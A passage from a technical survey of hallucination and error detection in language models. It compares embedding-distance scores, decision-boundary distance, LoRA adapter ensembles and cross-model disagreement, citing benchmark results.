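where $\tau_{\text{within}}$ is the average over the four sources. For input RMD this average is 0.033, so it contributes only about 0.008 of the pooled 0.336. Nearly all the rest comes from differences between sources. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the average rating was 0.70 for BBC articles, 0.62 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.45 for Reddit stories and 0.38 for chat dialogues. RMD places the sources in roughly that order. The classifier largely lumps other publishers' news together with Reddit and chat, which helps explain its low pooled correlation.

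This kind of correlation is useful to an operator whose users send a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar texts, but its size depends on the mixture. The experiment gave each source an equal share, so three-quarters of the pairs contained texts from different sources. If 95% of requests were BBC articles and 5% were chat dialogues, fewer than 10% of pairs would contain texts from different sources.

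In translation, perplexity predicted quality better than embedding distance did, even when the test sets were pooled. Ren and colleagues measured quality with BLEURT, an automatic metric. Across ten test sets, the correlation with BLEURT ranged from −0.071 to 0.197 for input RMD and from 0.222 to 0.389 for perplexity. With all ten pooled, it was 0.195 for input RMD, 0.286 for perplexity and only 0.007 for plain input MD. When the system withheld the most suspect translations first, distance gave better results than perplexity only after it had withheld about 65% of all translations.

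### Distance scores on question-answering benchmarks

Vashurin and colleagues took their reference data from the same benchmark as the test questions, so a distance score could succeed only by separating good answers from bad ones within a single dataset. These are the PRRs for Mistral 7B, with distances computed from the embeddings of generated answers:

| Score | CoQA (questions about a passage) | TriviaQA (trivia) | MMLU (multiple choice) | GSM8k (word problems) | Mean |
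|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| MD | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| RMD | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Results were nearly the same for a second model, Stable LM 2 12B. Its mean PRR was 0.43 for sequence probability, 0.02 for MD, 0.00 for RMD and 0.10 for robust density estimation. On trivia questions, all three distance scores had negative PRR for both models, so using them to reject answers tended to remove the better ones.

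The word problems are the exception, though sequence probability still did better on them. One possible reason for the exception is that the model writes out its working. Reference answers in GSM8k average 129 tokens, compared with three or four in the other question sets, and a long solution that goes wrong has more chances to look unusual. Length can't be the whole explanation, because distance also failed on translations of about 33 tokens. With quality measured by COMET, MD had PRRs between −0.05 and 0.06 on those translations, while sequence probability had PRRs between 0.31 and 0.50.

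Vashurin and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and grouped the outputs by length. MD had a negative PRR in six of the seven groups, and it fell to −0.48 for outputs of 7 to 24 characters. Pooling may explain some of this, since distances from different reference sets are not on a common scale.

These results are consistent with the near-zero correlation on BBC summaries. When every question comes from the same source as the reference data, distance mostly measures variation unrelated to whether the model answers correctly.

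### One distance for each token

Embedding distance might fail to predict wrong answers because researchers compute it from the wrong layer or lose too much information by averaging over tokens. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova et al., 2025) tested both possibilities on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using eleven datasets.

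Taking embeddings from a different layer did not improve the whole-sequence scores. In most cases MD, RMD and robust density estimation had PRRs near or below zero whichever layer was used, and the last layer was usually the best. GSM8k was again the exception, but even there the scores did not beat sequence probability.

Computing a distance for each token worked better. The full method has these steps:

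1. The model answers a set of training questions, and a quality check marks the good answers. For datasets with short or multiple-choice answers, and for GSM8k, an answer has to match the reference exactly. For the others, it needs more than 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency.
2. At every layer $l$, the method fits a Gaussian, with mean $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$, to the embeddings of all the tokens in the good answers.
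3. For a new answer of $N$ tokens, it computes each token's distance at each layer and averages over the tokens:

$$D_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h_l(t_i)-\mu_l\big)^\top \Sigma_l^{-1}\big(h_l(t_i)-\mu_l\big).$$

4. Distances at neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, which would make a regression unstable. Principal component analysis therefore compresses the list $D_1, D_2, \dots$ into ten numbers, each a weighted combination of the layers.
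5. A linear regression learns to predict answer quality from those ten numbers.

The method fits the Gaussians on one part of the training data and the regression on the other, then refits the Gaussians on all the data. A relative version subtracts a background distance from each token's distance, as RMD does for whole texts.

The order of averaging and measuring matters. If $\bar h$ is the average of the token embeddings, and the mean and covariance stay the same, the average distance splits into two parts:

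$$D = (\bar h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar h-\mu) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\bar h)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h_i-\bar h).$$

The first part is the distance of the tokens' average, and a whole-sequence score keeps only this part. The second part measures how the tokens spread around that average. In Hofmann and colleagues' two-token example, only the second part can separate familiar from unfamiliar texts.

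Before any regression, token-level MD outperformed whole-sequence MD on every dataset except SamSum (dialogue summaries), where the two were similar. Its best layers were usually in the middle of the network. Keeping only good answers consistently improved PRR, with gains of 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD (medical questions) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). The exact cutoff mattered little on most datasets, but on MedQUAD an AlignScore cutoff of 0.3 worked clearly better than the alternatives, because 0.1 let in wrong answers and 0.8 excluded some right ones.

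### Results without sequence probability

Vazhentsev and colleagues get their best results by adding sequence probability to the regression, but the version without it shows more clearly what distance contributes. The table compares PRRs for that version, which uses the relative token-level score, with PRRs for sequence probability alone. Quality is measured by accuracy on MMLU and GSM8k and by AlignScore on the other datasets.

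| Dataset | Llama: probability | Llama: token distance | Gemma: probability | Gemma: token distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.772 | 0.450 |
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.527 | 0.326 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.614 | 0.588 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.784 | 0.537 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.187 | 0.293 |
| GSM8k | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.425 | 0.550 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.559 | −0.071 | 0.479 |
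| PubMedQA (biomedical) | −0.011 | 0.213 | −0.214 | 0.299 |
| XSum (BBC summaries) | −0.128 | 0.181 | −0.139 | 0.239 |

All the token-level values are well above zero, a large improvement on the whole-sequence scores. They are still lower than the values for sequence probability on TriviaQA, CoQA and SciQ, where answers are short. The gap is widest on TriviaQA, which asks for facts from memory and so is the closest of these tests to a case where a chatbot should admit it does not know.

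Token distance beats sequence probability on word problems, long medical answers and BBC summaries, partly because sequence probability is a weak baseline on long answers. Perplexity, which corrects for length, had a PRR of 0.438 on MedQUAD with Llama and 0.321 with Gemma. Token distance still did better, at 0.559 and 0.479, but its lead over perplexity was much smaller than its lead over sequence probability, especially for Gemma. When ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, replaced AlignScore, perplexity beat token distance on Gemma's MedQUAD answers by 0.757 to 0.610. The GSM8k word problems are stronger evidence for token distance, because perplexity did worse there than sequence probability for both models.

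A long answer can also mix true and false claims. Vazhentsev and colleagues had Mistral 7B write long texts and scored the individual claims in them. Token distance had an AUROC of 0.647 for finding false claims, slightly above the 0.620 for the probability of the claim's own tokens. A more elaborate probability measure, which checks whether the model's alternative word choices would have changed the claim's meaning, reached 0.716.

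### Unfamiliarity or correctness

The token-level score is based on distance, but it doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone. Plain MD requires only examples of familiar text, while the token-level method also requires model answers graded by a person or an automatic check. It uses the grades to choose which tokens define the reference set and to train the regression. The regression can give a layer negative weight, in which case a larger distance at that layer lowers the estimated risk of a wrong answer.

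Bayes' rule shows how the same formula can measure either property. Let $p(z \mid \text{right})$ be the density of the embeddings of right answers and $p(z \mid \text{wrong})$ that of wrong ones. The log-odds that an answer with embedding $z$ is wrong are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid z)}{P(\text{right}\mid z)} = \log\frac{p(z\mid\text{wrong})}{p(z\mid\text{right})} + \log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}.$$

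The last term is the same for every answer. If one fits the reference Gaussian to correct answers and the background Gaussian to wrong ones, the other term on the right-hand side is half the RMD plus a constant. RMD then ranks answers by their probability of being wrong, to the extent that the Gaussians describe the data. With news articles as the reference and web pages as the background, the same calculation ranks texts by how unlike news they are. The method of Vazhentsev and colleagues is between these two cases, since its reference consists of good answers but its background is a separate dataset.

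*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) trains a detector on pairs of internal states, one from a factual output and one from a hallucinated (made-up or false) output. A network projects each state into a smaller space, where a density model assigns it a probability. The training objective raises the density of factual states and pushes hallucinated states into low-density regions, at least a set margin away. Low density goes with hallucination in such a model only because the training arranged the space that way, so the link is not evidence that hallucinations are naturally unusual.

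The token-level score is still just as useful to an operator who has graded answers. Distances also seem to be good inputs for a correctness detector. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared their distance-based score with SAPLMA, a small neural network trained to predict truthfulness from a middle layer's embeddings. With Llama, and quality measured as in the table above, the distance-based score had the higher PRR on eight of the eleven datasets. On CoQA its PRR was 0.324, compared with 0.082 for SAPLMA, but on TriviaQA SAPLMA had the higher PRR, 0.522 compared with 0.394.

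But *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* recommends interpreting plain distance as a measure of familiarity, and that interpretation no longer fits the regression's score. An operator also can't assume that the score will give warning of an entirely new kind of question, because the regression was fitted to errors on particular tasks and performs worse on datasets left out of its training.

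*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) notes that most hallucination benchmarks obtain false answers by instructing a model to write them, and the instruction can leave traces in the text. A detector trained on these answers may learn to recognize deliberate falsehoods, which may not resemble the mistakes a model makes when it tries to answer correctly. The paper also argues that angles between embeddings cannot separate a wrong answer from a right one if the wrong answer stays within the correct conceptual frame. For instance, an answer that gives the wrong year for a treaty has the same subject and form as the correct answer. The argument concerns angles between texts and does not cover every internal state, but it is consistent with the weak results for whole-sequence distance on trivia.

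### Distance to the model's decision boundaries

Another geometric approach comes from OOD detection in image classifiers and needs neither graded answers nor a reference set. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, apply it to language models by treating each next-token prediction as a classification, with the vocabulary as the classes. They count any incorrect answer as a hallucination.

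At each step, the model has a final vector $z$ and a stored weight vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The token's raw score, or logit, is $w_v^\top z + b_v$, where $b_v$ is a constant. Let $\hat c$ be the token with the highest logit. Liu and colleagues' stronger score measures how far $z$ would have to move before another token $c$ drew level with it:

$$D(z,c) = \frac{\left|(w_{\hat c}-w_c)^\top z + b_{\hat c}-b_c\right|}{\|w_{\hat c}-w_c\|}.$$

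They divide this distance by $\|z-\mu\|$, where $\mu$ is the average final vector in training, and average the result over the alternative tokens and then over the whole answer. A small value means the model was often close to producing a different token. Another score, which takes less compute, measures how closely $z-\mu$ aligns with the top token's weight vector.

Nobody outside the developer can compute the true $\mu$ for a large pretraining corpus, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where all tokens' logits are as close to equal as possible. In models without the constants $b_v$, this point is the origin. On commonsense questions, the score that needs less computation had an AUROC of 0.661 with the origin. With an average computed from the benchmark's training questions instead, its AUROC was 0.628, no better than perplexity at 0.632.

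That result says something about what the score measures. With $\mu$ and the constants at zero, it becomes

$$\frac{D(z,c)}{\|z\|} = \frac{(w_{\hat c}-w_c)^\top z}{\|w_{\hat c}-w_c\|\,\|z\|},$$

and the numerator is exactly $\log(p_{\hat c}/p_c)$, the log-odds between the two tokens at the model's standard temperature setting. The score is therefore a rescaled form of the model's own confidence. It comes from research on OOD detection, but it contains no comparison with training data.

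Liu and colleagues tested the two scores on commonsense questions (CSQA), GSM8k and algebra problems (AQuA), and had the models reason step by step. These are AUROCs for error prediction, with boundary distance averaged over the whole vocabulary:

| Model | Score | CSQA | GSM8k | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| | Sequence probability | 0.616 | 0.709 | 0.691 |
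| | Closeness to weight vector | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| | Boundary distance | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| | Sequence probability | 0.649 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
| | Closeness to weight vector | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| | Boundary distance | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3 32B | Perplexity | 0.584 | 0.769 | 0.539 |
| | Sequence probability | 0.593 | 0.750 | 0.580 |
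| | Closeness to weight vector | 0.645 | 0.758 | 0.603 |
| | Boundary distance | 0.657 | 0.806 | 0.654 |

Boundary distance beat the better of the two baselines by 0.03 to 0.07 in every comparison. AQuA has only 254 questions, so small differences there may be chance, but the direction is consistent. Using only the most likely alternatives helped a little. With 1,000 of them, the AUROC for Llama on CSQA rose from 0.682 to 0.692. Boundary distance computed over the whole vocabulary also beat perplexity on CSQA when Llama sampled its tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one. The calculation added less than a millisecond to the 32 milliseconds that each token took.

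Boundary distance sometimes had a smaller lead over methods that compare several sampled answers. On GSM8k, one such method, SelfCheckGPT, reached 0.743 with Llama and 0.762 with Qwen 2.5, within about 0.01 of boundary distance. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method's advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long. Boundary distance, like token-level distance, is therefore weaker on short factual answers.

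### Model size

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Vashurin and colleagues computed distances on models of 7 and 12 billion parameters. Vazhentsev and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion and say they lacked the computing power to test one with 70 billion. Liu and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion. Few studies appear to have tested any of these scores on models of 70 billion parameters or more, and outside researchers can't compute them for commercial models whose internal states are hidden.

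On CSQA, boundary distance beat perplexity in Qwen3 models by 0.043 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.018 at 1.7 billion, 0.066 at 4 billion, 0.082 at 8 billion and 0.072 at 32 billion. The advantage does not fade with size over this range. There is no comparable series for Mahalanobis distance, and a larger model trained on more text could differ both in how often it gets unfamiliar questions wrong and in how its embeddings represent them.

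## Disagreement among fine-tuned adapters and ensembles

Unlike embedding distance, ensemble disagreement needs no reference set once training is over.

### Building an adapter ensemble

The classic recipe for an ensemble is to train one network several times from different random starting weights. Language models make this difficult for two reasons. Storing several copies of a large model takes a lot of memory, and copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model all start from the same weights, which removes an important source of variety. In *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) addressed both problems with adapters. The pretrained weight matrix $W^*$ stays frozen, and each ensemble member $m$ adds its own correction:

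$$W_m = W^* + \alpha B_m A_m .$$

The matrix $W^*$ is $d \times k$, $B_m$ is $d \times r$ and $A_m$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. In LLaMA-13B, the model that Wang and colleagues used, an attention matrix has about 26 million entries, while its correction with $r = 8$ has only about 82,000.

Training starts with $B_m$ at zero, so every member begins as an exact copy of the pretrained model. The numbers in $A_m$ start out random, which sends the members in different directions, and each member also sees the training examples in a different order. To answer a question $x$, the ensemble averages the members' probabilities for each possible answer $y$:

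$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x).$$

Developers can deliberately make the adapters more varied. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) gave their five adapters different ranks and learning rates, attached them to different parts of the network, and trained each on a different random resample of the data.

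### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a prediction, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, measures in bits how widely it spreads over the possible answers. For an ensemble, the entropy of the average prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{MI}, \qquad \text{MI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_y p_m(y)\log_2\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)} .$$

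The first part, the expected entropy, measures how unsure the members are individually. The second part, the mutual information, measures how far their predictions differ from the average prediction. It is zero when all members predict the same distribution, however unsure they are.

Suppose three adapters choose between two options, A and B, and B is correct. The table gives three sets of probabilities for A:

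| Probability of A from each adapter | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.5, 0.05 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

In the top row, all the adapters are unsure, so the entropy is at its maximum but there is no disagreement. In the middle row, the average prediction is the same, but almost half the entropy comes from disagreement. In the bottom row, all three adapters are confident and wrong, so mutual information is zero, entropy is low, and neither measure reveals the error.

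Mutual information is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, the kind that should shrink as training data grows. It is therefore a natural signal for unfamiliar inputs, but not necessarily for errors. In the top and middle rows, the average gives each option a probability of 0.5, so if such averages are accurate, the ensemble is wrong half the time in both cases. Yet mutual information is much higher for the middle row, and the top row scores the same as a question on which every adapter is confident in the same answer. Mutual information leaves out the uncertainty that the adapters share, even though that uncertainty is also evidence of likely errors.

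For longer answers, one can compute mutual information at every token and combine the values, but a plain average can hide the important tokens. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which scores generated code this way, notes that adapters trivially agree on indentation, brackets and keywords. It therefore averages only over the positions with the highest mutual information.

### Early results on multiple-choice questions

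Wang and colleagues trained five adapters on each of six multiple-choice question sets. The ensemble of five was usually more accurate than a single adapter, and its probabilities usually matched its accuracy better. Monte Carlo dropout, which trains one adapter and runs it several times while randomly switching off some of its inputs, improved only slightly on a single ordinary run.

The comparison with last-layer ensembles, which fine-tune only the model's output layer, is more mixed. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better:

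| Question set | Accuracy: adapters | Accuracy: last layer | Calibration error: adapters | Calibration error: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| MMLU science and engineering | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

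The adapters were far more accurate on every set, but the last-layer ensembles had lower calibration error on four of the six. The adapters did worst on the two MMLU sets, which had only about 400 training questions each. Ensembling didn't eliminate the overconfidence that came from training for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on so few examples. A strong penalty on large values in $B_m$ reduced the overconfidence but often lowered accuracy somewhat.

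Wang and colleagues also varied the sources of randomness separately on CommonsenseQA. Random starting values or random data order alone was enough for a useful ensemble, but data order contributed more. This may be because all the adapters begin as the same function, whatever the values in $A_m$. Each added member helped less as the ensemble grew towards 20. The benefit of ensembling could disappear if training stopped very early or strongly penalized departures from the pretrained model's predictions, since both keep the members alike.

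The ensembles were poor at OOD detection. In two of three tests with questions from outside the fine-tuning set, the AUROC was around 0.5 or lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to answer the unfamiliar questions too, leaving no difference to detect. The score was the highest probability in the averaged prediction, not mutual information, so these results don't test whether disagreement can detect OOD questions.

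Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, tested mutual information using five adapters on Mistral-7B. With adapters trained on CommonsenseQA, both entropy and mutual information tended to be higher on MMLU questions, as they should be, but the separation was far from complete. With adapters trained on MMLU science and engineering questions, both measures were higher on new questions from those subjects than on commonsense or social science questions, the opposite of what they should show. Balabanov and Linander's explanation is that the science questions were too hard for the model to learn from, while it already knew how to answer the others.

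Balabanov and Linander also plotted entropy and mutual information separately for right and wrong answers. When the adapters trained on commonsense questions got science questions wrong, many of the errors had high entropy and low mutual information, as in the top row of the three-adapter example, which means the adapters were all unsure in the same way. They argue that this kind of uncertainty can come from the limits of the model's architecture, such as when a model has to give the square root of 123,456,789. The question has one right answer, but no adapter can compute it, so their predictions are all similarly uncertain.

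The pattern also changed as training continued past the best epoch. Mutual information on science questions rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. On social science questions, entropy fell and more of the wrong answers became confident. An operator who tunes training only for accuracy could miss these changes, because accuracy on the adapters' own subject hardly dropped.

### Bayesian LoRA

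An ensemble can be seen as a rough substitute for Bayesian inference, which would assign a probability to every setting of the adapter's weights based on the training data. Other methods approximate this distribution, the posterior, without training several adapters. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) lists three. Variational methods learn a distribution over the weights during fine-tuning, and stochastic weight averaging uses the path the weights take during training. Laplace approximation trains one adapter normally, then fits a Gaussian around its weights that is wide in directions where changing the weights would not make the fit to the data much worse. Samples from any of these distributions can serve as ensemble members.

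All of these methods need a prior, an assumption about how large the weight changes are likely to be before any fine-tuning. If every entry of $A$ and $B$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the correction is $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, each entry of the correction is a sum of $r$ products with a variance of $\sigma^4$ each. Its variance is therefore

$$\theta = r\,\sigma^4 \cdot \frac{\alpha^2}{r^2} = \frac{(\alpha\sigma^2)^2}{r}.$$

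For small weight changes, the prior alone gives the model's output on an input $x$ a variance of about $\theta\,\|g(x)\|^2$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the adapted weights. Before training, the simulated models therefore disagree more on inputs where the output is sensitive to those weights. They also disagree more on every input if the developer assumes a larger $\sigma$, so their disagreement is partly a product of the modelling assumptions.

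Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate $\theta$ from the fine-tuning data before training starts. They tested the result with a Laplace approximation on RoBERTa-large, an older language model, using mutual information to separate the task's own test inputs from another task's. For models trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, with news stories as the OOD inputs, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.81. For a model trained to sort news by topic, with film reviews as the OOD inputs, it was 0.83 to 0.90. Setting the prior in other ways changed these figures even though the fine-tuned weights stayed the same. The detection is good but not remarkable, given how little news stories and reviews have in common. The experiment did not measure whether mutual information identified wrong answers.

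### Ranking wrong answers

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) was an early test of whether ensemble members disagree more when the ensemble's predictions are less accurate. A reward model predicts which of two texts people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train other models. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned ensembles of reward models on human comparisons of summaries. All members started from the same pretrained model, but each had its own randomly initialized final layer and its own resample of the data. Fine-tuning updated all of each member's weights.

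They first used disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next, and this worked no better than choosing at random. To find out why, they trained another model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth, so that they could measure each ensemble's error without noise from human labels. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, and even the latter explains only about 13% of the variance. The ensemble's average probabilities were still reasonably well calibrated.

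Manchingal and colleagues provide a more direct comparison for question answering. Their table of AUROCs for error prediction with Gemma-2-9B includes these scores:

| Score | CoQA (questions about a passage) | TriviaQA with a passage | TriviaQA from memory | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model: highest probability | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.702 | 0.863 | 0.760 |
| Original model: entropy | 0.786 | 0.850 | 0.729 | 0.866 | 0.762 |
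| One adapter with Laplace approximation | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.789 | 0.924 | 0.805 |
| Five adapters: entropy of the average | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.777 | 0.944 | 0.834 |
| Five adapters: mutual information | 0.723 | 0.787 | 0.706 | 0.941 | 0.815 |
| Five adapters: lowest probability | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.942 | 0.830 |

Mutual information ranked errors worse than the entropy of the same five adapters on every dataset. On CoQA and on TriviaQA with a passage, it also did worse than the original model's highest probability. When the system answered only the 80% of memory-based TriviaQA questions that looked safest, it got 83.5% right using entropy and 78.0% using mutual information, although both measures were applied to the same answers.

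Formatting may explain some of the gap. Manchingal and colleagues found that adapters often disagree about how an answer begins, such as whether to capitalize the first word, while agreeing on its content. Multiple-choice answers avoid this problem, and mutual information came close to entropy on them.

Comparing the ensemble with the original model does not isolate the benefit of ensembling, because the original model was not fine-tuned on these tasks and each row's AUROC is computed on that system's own errors. The single adapter with a Laplace approximation is a closer control. Its AUROC was slightly higher than that of the five-adapter average's entropy on the three open-ended datasets and lower on the two multiple-choice ones, which suggests that much of the improvement over the original model came from fine-tuning.

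To corrupt the inputs, Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage or supporting fact that came with a question, or the question itself where there was no such material. Mutual information was weaker than entropy at predicting errors, but it detected these changes better on four of the five datasets. On CoQA its AUROC was 0.854, against 0.830 for entropy, though on two of the four datasets the difference was less than 0.01.

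The score that performs best overall in the table is the lowest probability that any adapter gives to the chosen answer. A low value is a warning that the adapters are unsure or disagree. For option A in the three-adapter example, it is 0.5 when all the adapters are unsure, 0.05 when they disagree and 0.95 when they are confidently wrong. For open-ended answers, Manchingal and colleagues first group the possible answers by meaning and add up each adapter's probability within a group. This grouping may explain some of the score's advantage on open-ended questions, since it removes differences in spelling.

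They also turn these probabilities into a rule for answering. The system gives a single answer only if the lowest probability that any adapter gives it exceeds the highest probability that any adapter gives to any alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers that remain possible. The rule needs no threshold, but adding adapters can only make it more cautious. On CoQA with Gemma, the system gave a single answer to 47.6% of questions with the right passage and to 3.6% after the passage was replaced. The system still gives a wrong answer if all the adapters are confident in it.

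Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, got much weaker results from adapter disagreement. They trained five adapters with different random seeds, took one answer from each, and measured how widely the answers differed in meaning. For comparison, they did the same with five answers sampled from one model and with one model's answers to five paraphrases of the question. These are the AUROCs for error prediction:

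| Dataset | Model | Adapters | Repeated sampling | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.499 | 0.731 | 0.705 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.498 | 0.636 | 0.761 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | Llama 3 8B | 0.598 | 0.533 | 0.518 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | Gemma 3 27B | 0.500 | 0.383 | 0.334 |

Adapter disagreement was no better than guessing in three of the four cases. The adapters may have given the same answer to nearly every question, which would tie almost all the scores and explain an AUROC so close to 0.5. This is plausible because Taparia and colleagues used identical adapter designs and trained for a single epoch at a learning rate of 0.00002. Manchingal and colleagues deliberately varied the designs and used learning rates 5 to 25 times as high. Taking only each adapter's top answer also discarded the probabilities, which could have revealed smaller differences.

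An operator can't assume that each of five adapters adds useful information. Before relying on their disagreement, the operator can check how often their answers differ, which requires no labelled data.

### Shared pretraining

Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensembles performed poorly because every member was fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few examples because it changes little of what that model learned, so the members remain similar.

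A simple model of the error shows why this limits disagreement as a signal. Let $t(x)$ be the probability that a perfectly informed model would give to an answer, and write each member's probability as

$$p_m(x) = t(x) + b(x) + e_m(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is an error that all members inherit and $e_m(x)$ is an independent error with mean zero and variance $v(x)$. The variance among the members estimates $v(x)$ and contains no information about $b(x)$. The expected squared error of the average is

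$$b(x)^2 + \frac{v(x)}{M}.$$

If $b = 0.4$ and $v = 0.01$, the expected squared error is 0.162 with five members and about 0.160 with a thousand. Adding members reduces the part of the error that disagreement can detect but leaves the inherited part unchanged. If the pretraining text repeated a false claim, every adapter may have learned it, and there is no reason to expect fine-tuning on other facts to make them disagree about it.

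Shared training can also make ensemble members agree on inputs that look nothing like the fine-tuning data. Manchingal and colleagues gave harmful requests to adapters trained on CoQA, a dataset of questions about passages. With Gemma, the lowest probability that any adapter assigned to the chosen answer averaged 0.93 on harmful requests, compared with 0.32 on ordinary instructions. Gemma had learned to refuse such requests before the adapters were trained, so the adapters refused almost unanimously. Refusing is correct here, but the agreement came from the shared model and did not depend on how familiar the requests were to the adapters.

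Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models separately, or building uncertainty into pretraining. Another option is to compare existing models from different developers.

### Correlated errors across models

Models from different developers have different weights and sometimes different designs, but they learn from overlapping text and make overlapping mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often both models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

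| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Even unrelated models could agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because test writers often include a tempting wrong option. But pairs from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more on their errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where the data allowed, architecture. If that trend continues, stronger models will be less useful as checks on one another.

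Some pairs of models almost always chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An operator who picks models from two different companies may therefore get no independent check on either model's errors.

Disagreement between models can be useful despite this overlap. Suppose two models each get 20% of four-option questions wrong, both are wrong on 12%, and they share a wrong answer in 60% of those cases. A system that answers only when they agree covers 79.2% of questions. It gives a wrong answer on 7.2% of all questions, so its risk is $7.2/79.2$, or about 9%, less than half of each model's 20% error rate. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on only 4% of questions and would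 choose the same wrong option in a third of those cases. The risk would then be about 2%, at a coverage of 65%.

Adding more models to an ensemble does not always expose an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would be expected to pick the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%. All 37 models gave the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 of them did on six others. A vote would have looked conclusive on those seven questions, though the models were visibly divided on many of the others.

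The most accurate models therefore don't always form the best ensemble. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a group averaging 81% accuracy fails because nearly all of its GPT models make the same errors. The paper's alternative is to add models one at a time, each time choosing the one that provides the most new information about the right answer.

### Abstaining on another model's objections

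Models can also criticize one another's answers, which uses more information than simply comparing them. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed two methods in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*. In Cooperate, a judge model decides whether to abstain after reading feedback on the proposed answer. The feedback comes from other models or from the same model prompted to act as several experts. In Compete, other models write passages supporting alternative answers, and the first model answers again after reading each one. The system abstains if the first model changes its answer in most of these trials.

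Feng and colleagues tested the methods on Mistral-7B, Llama 2 70B and ChatGPT, using four tasks. At least one version of their methods beat all 11 existing approaches in 9 of the 12 combinations. The table compares Cooperate, with other models as reviewers, to a threshold on the answering model's own token probability. The figures are abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the system rightly answered or rightly abstained:

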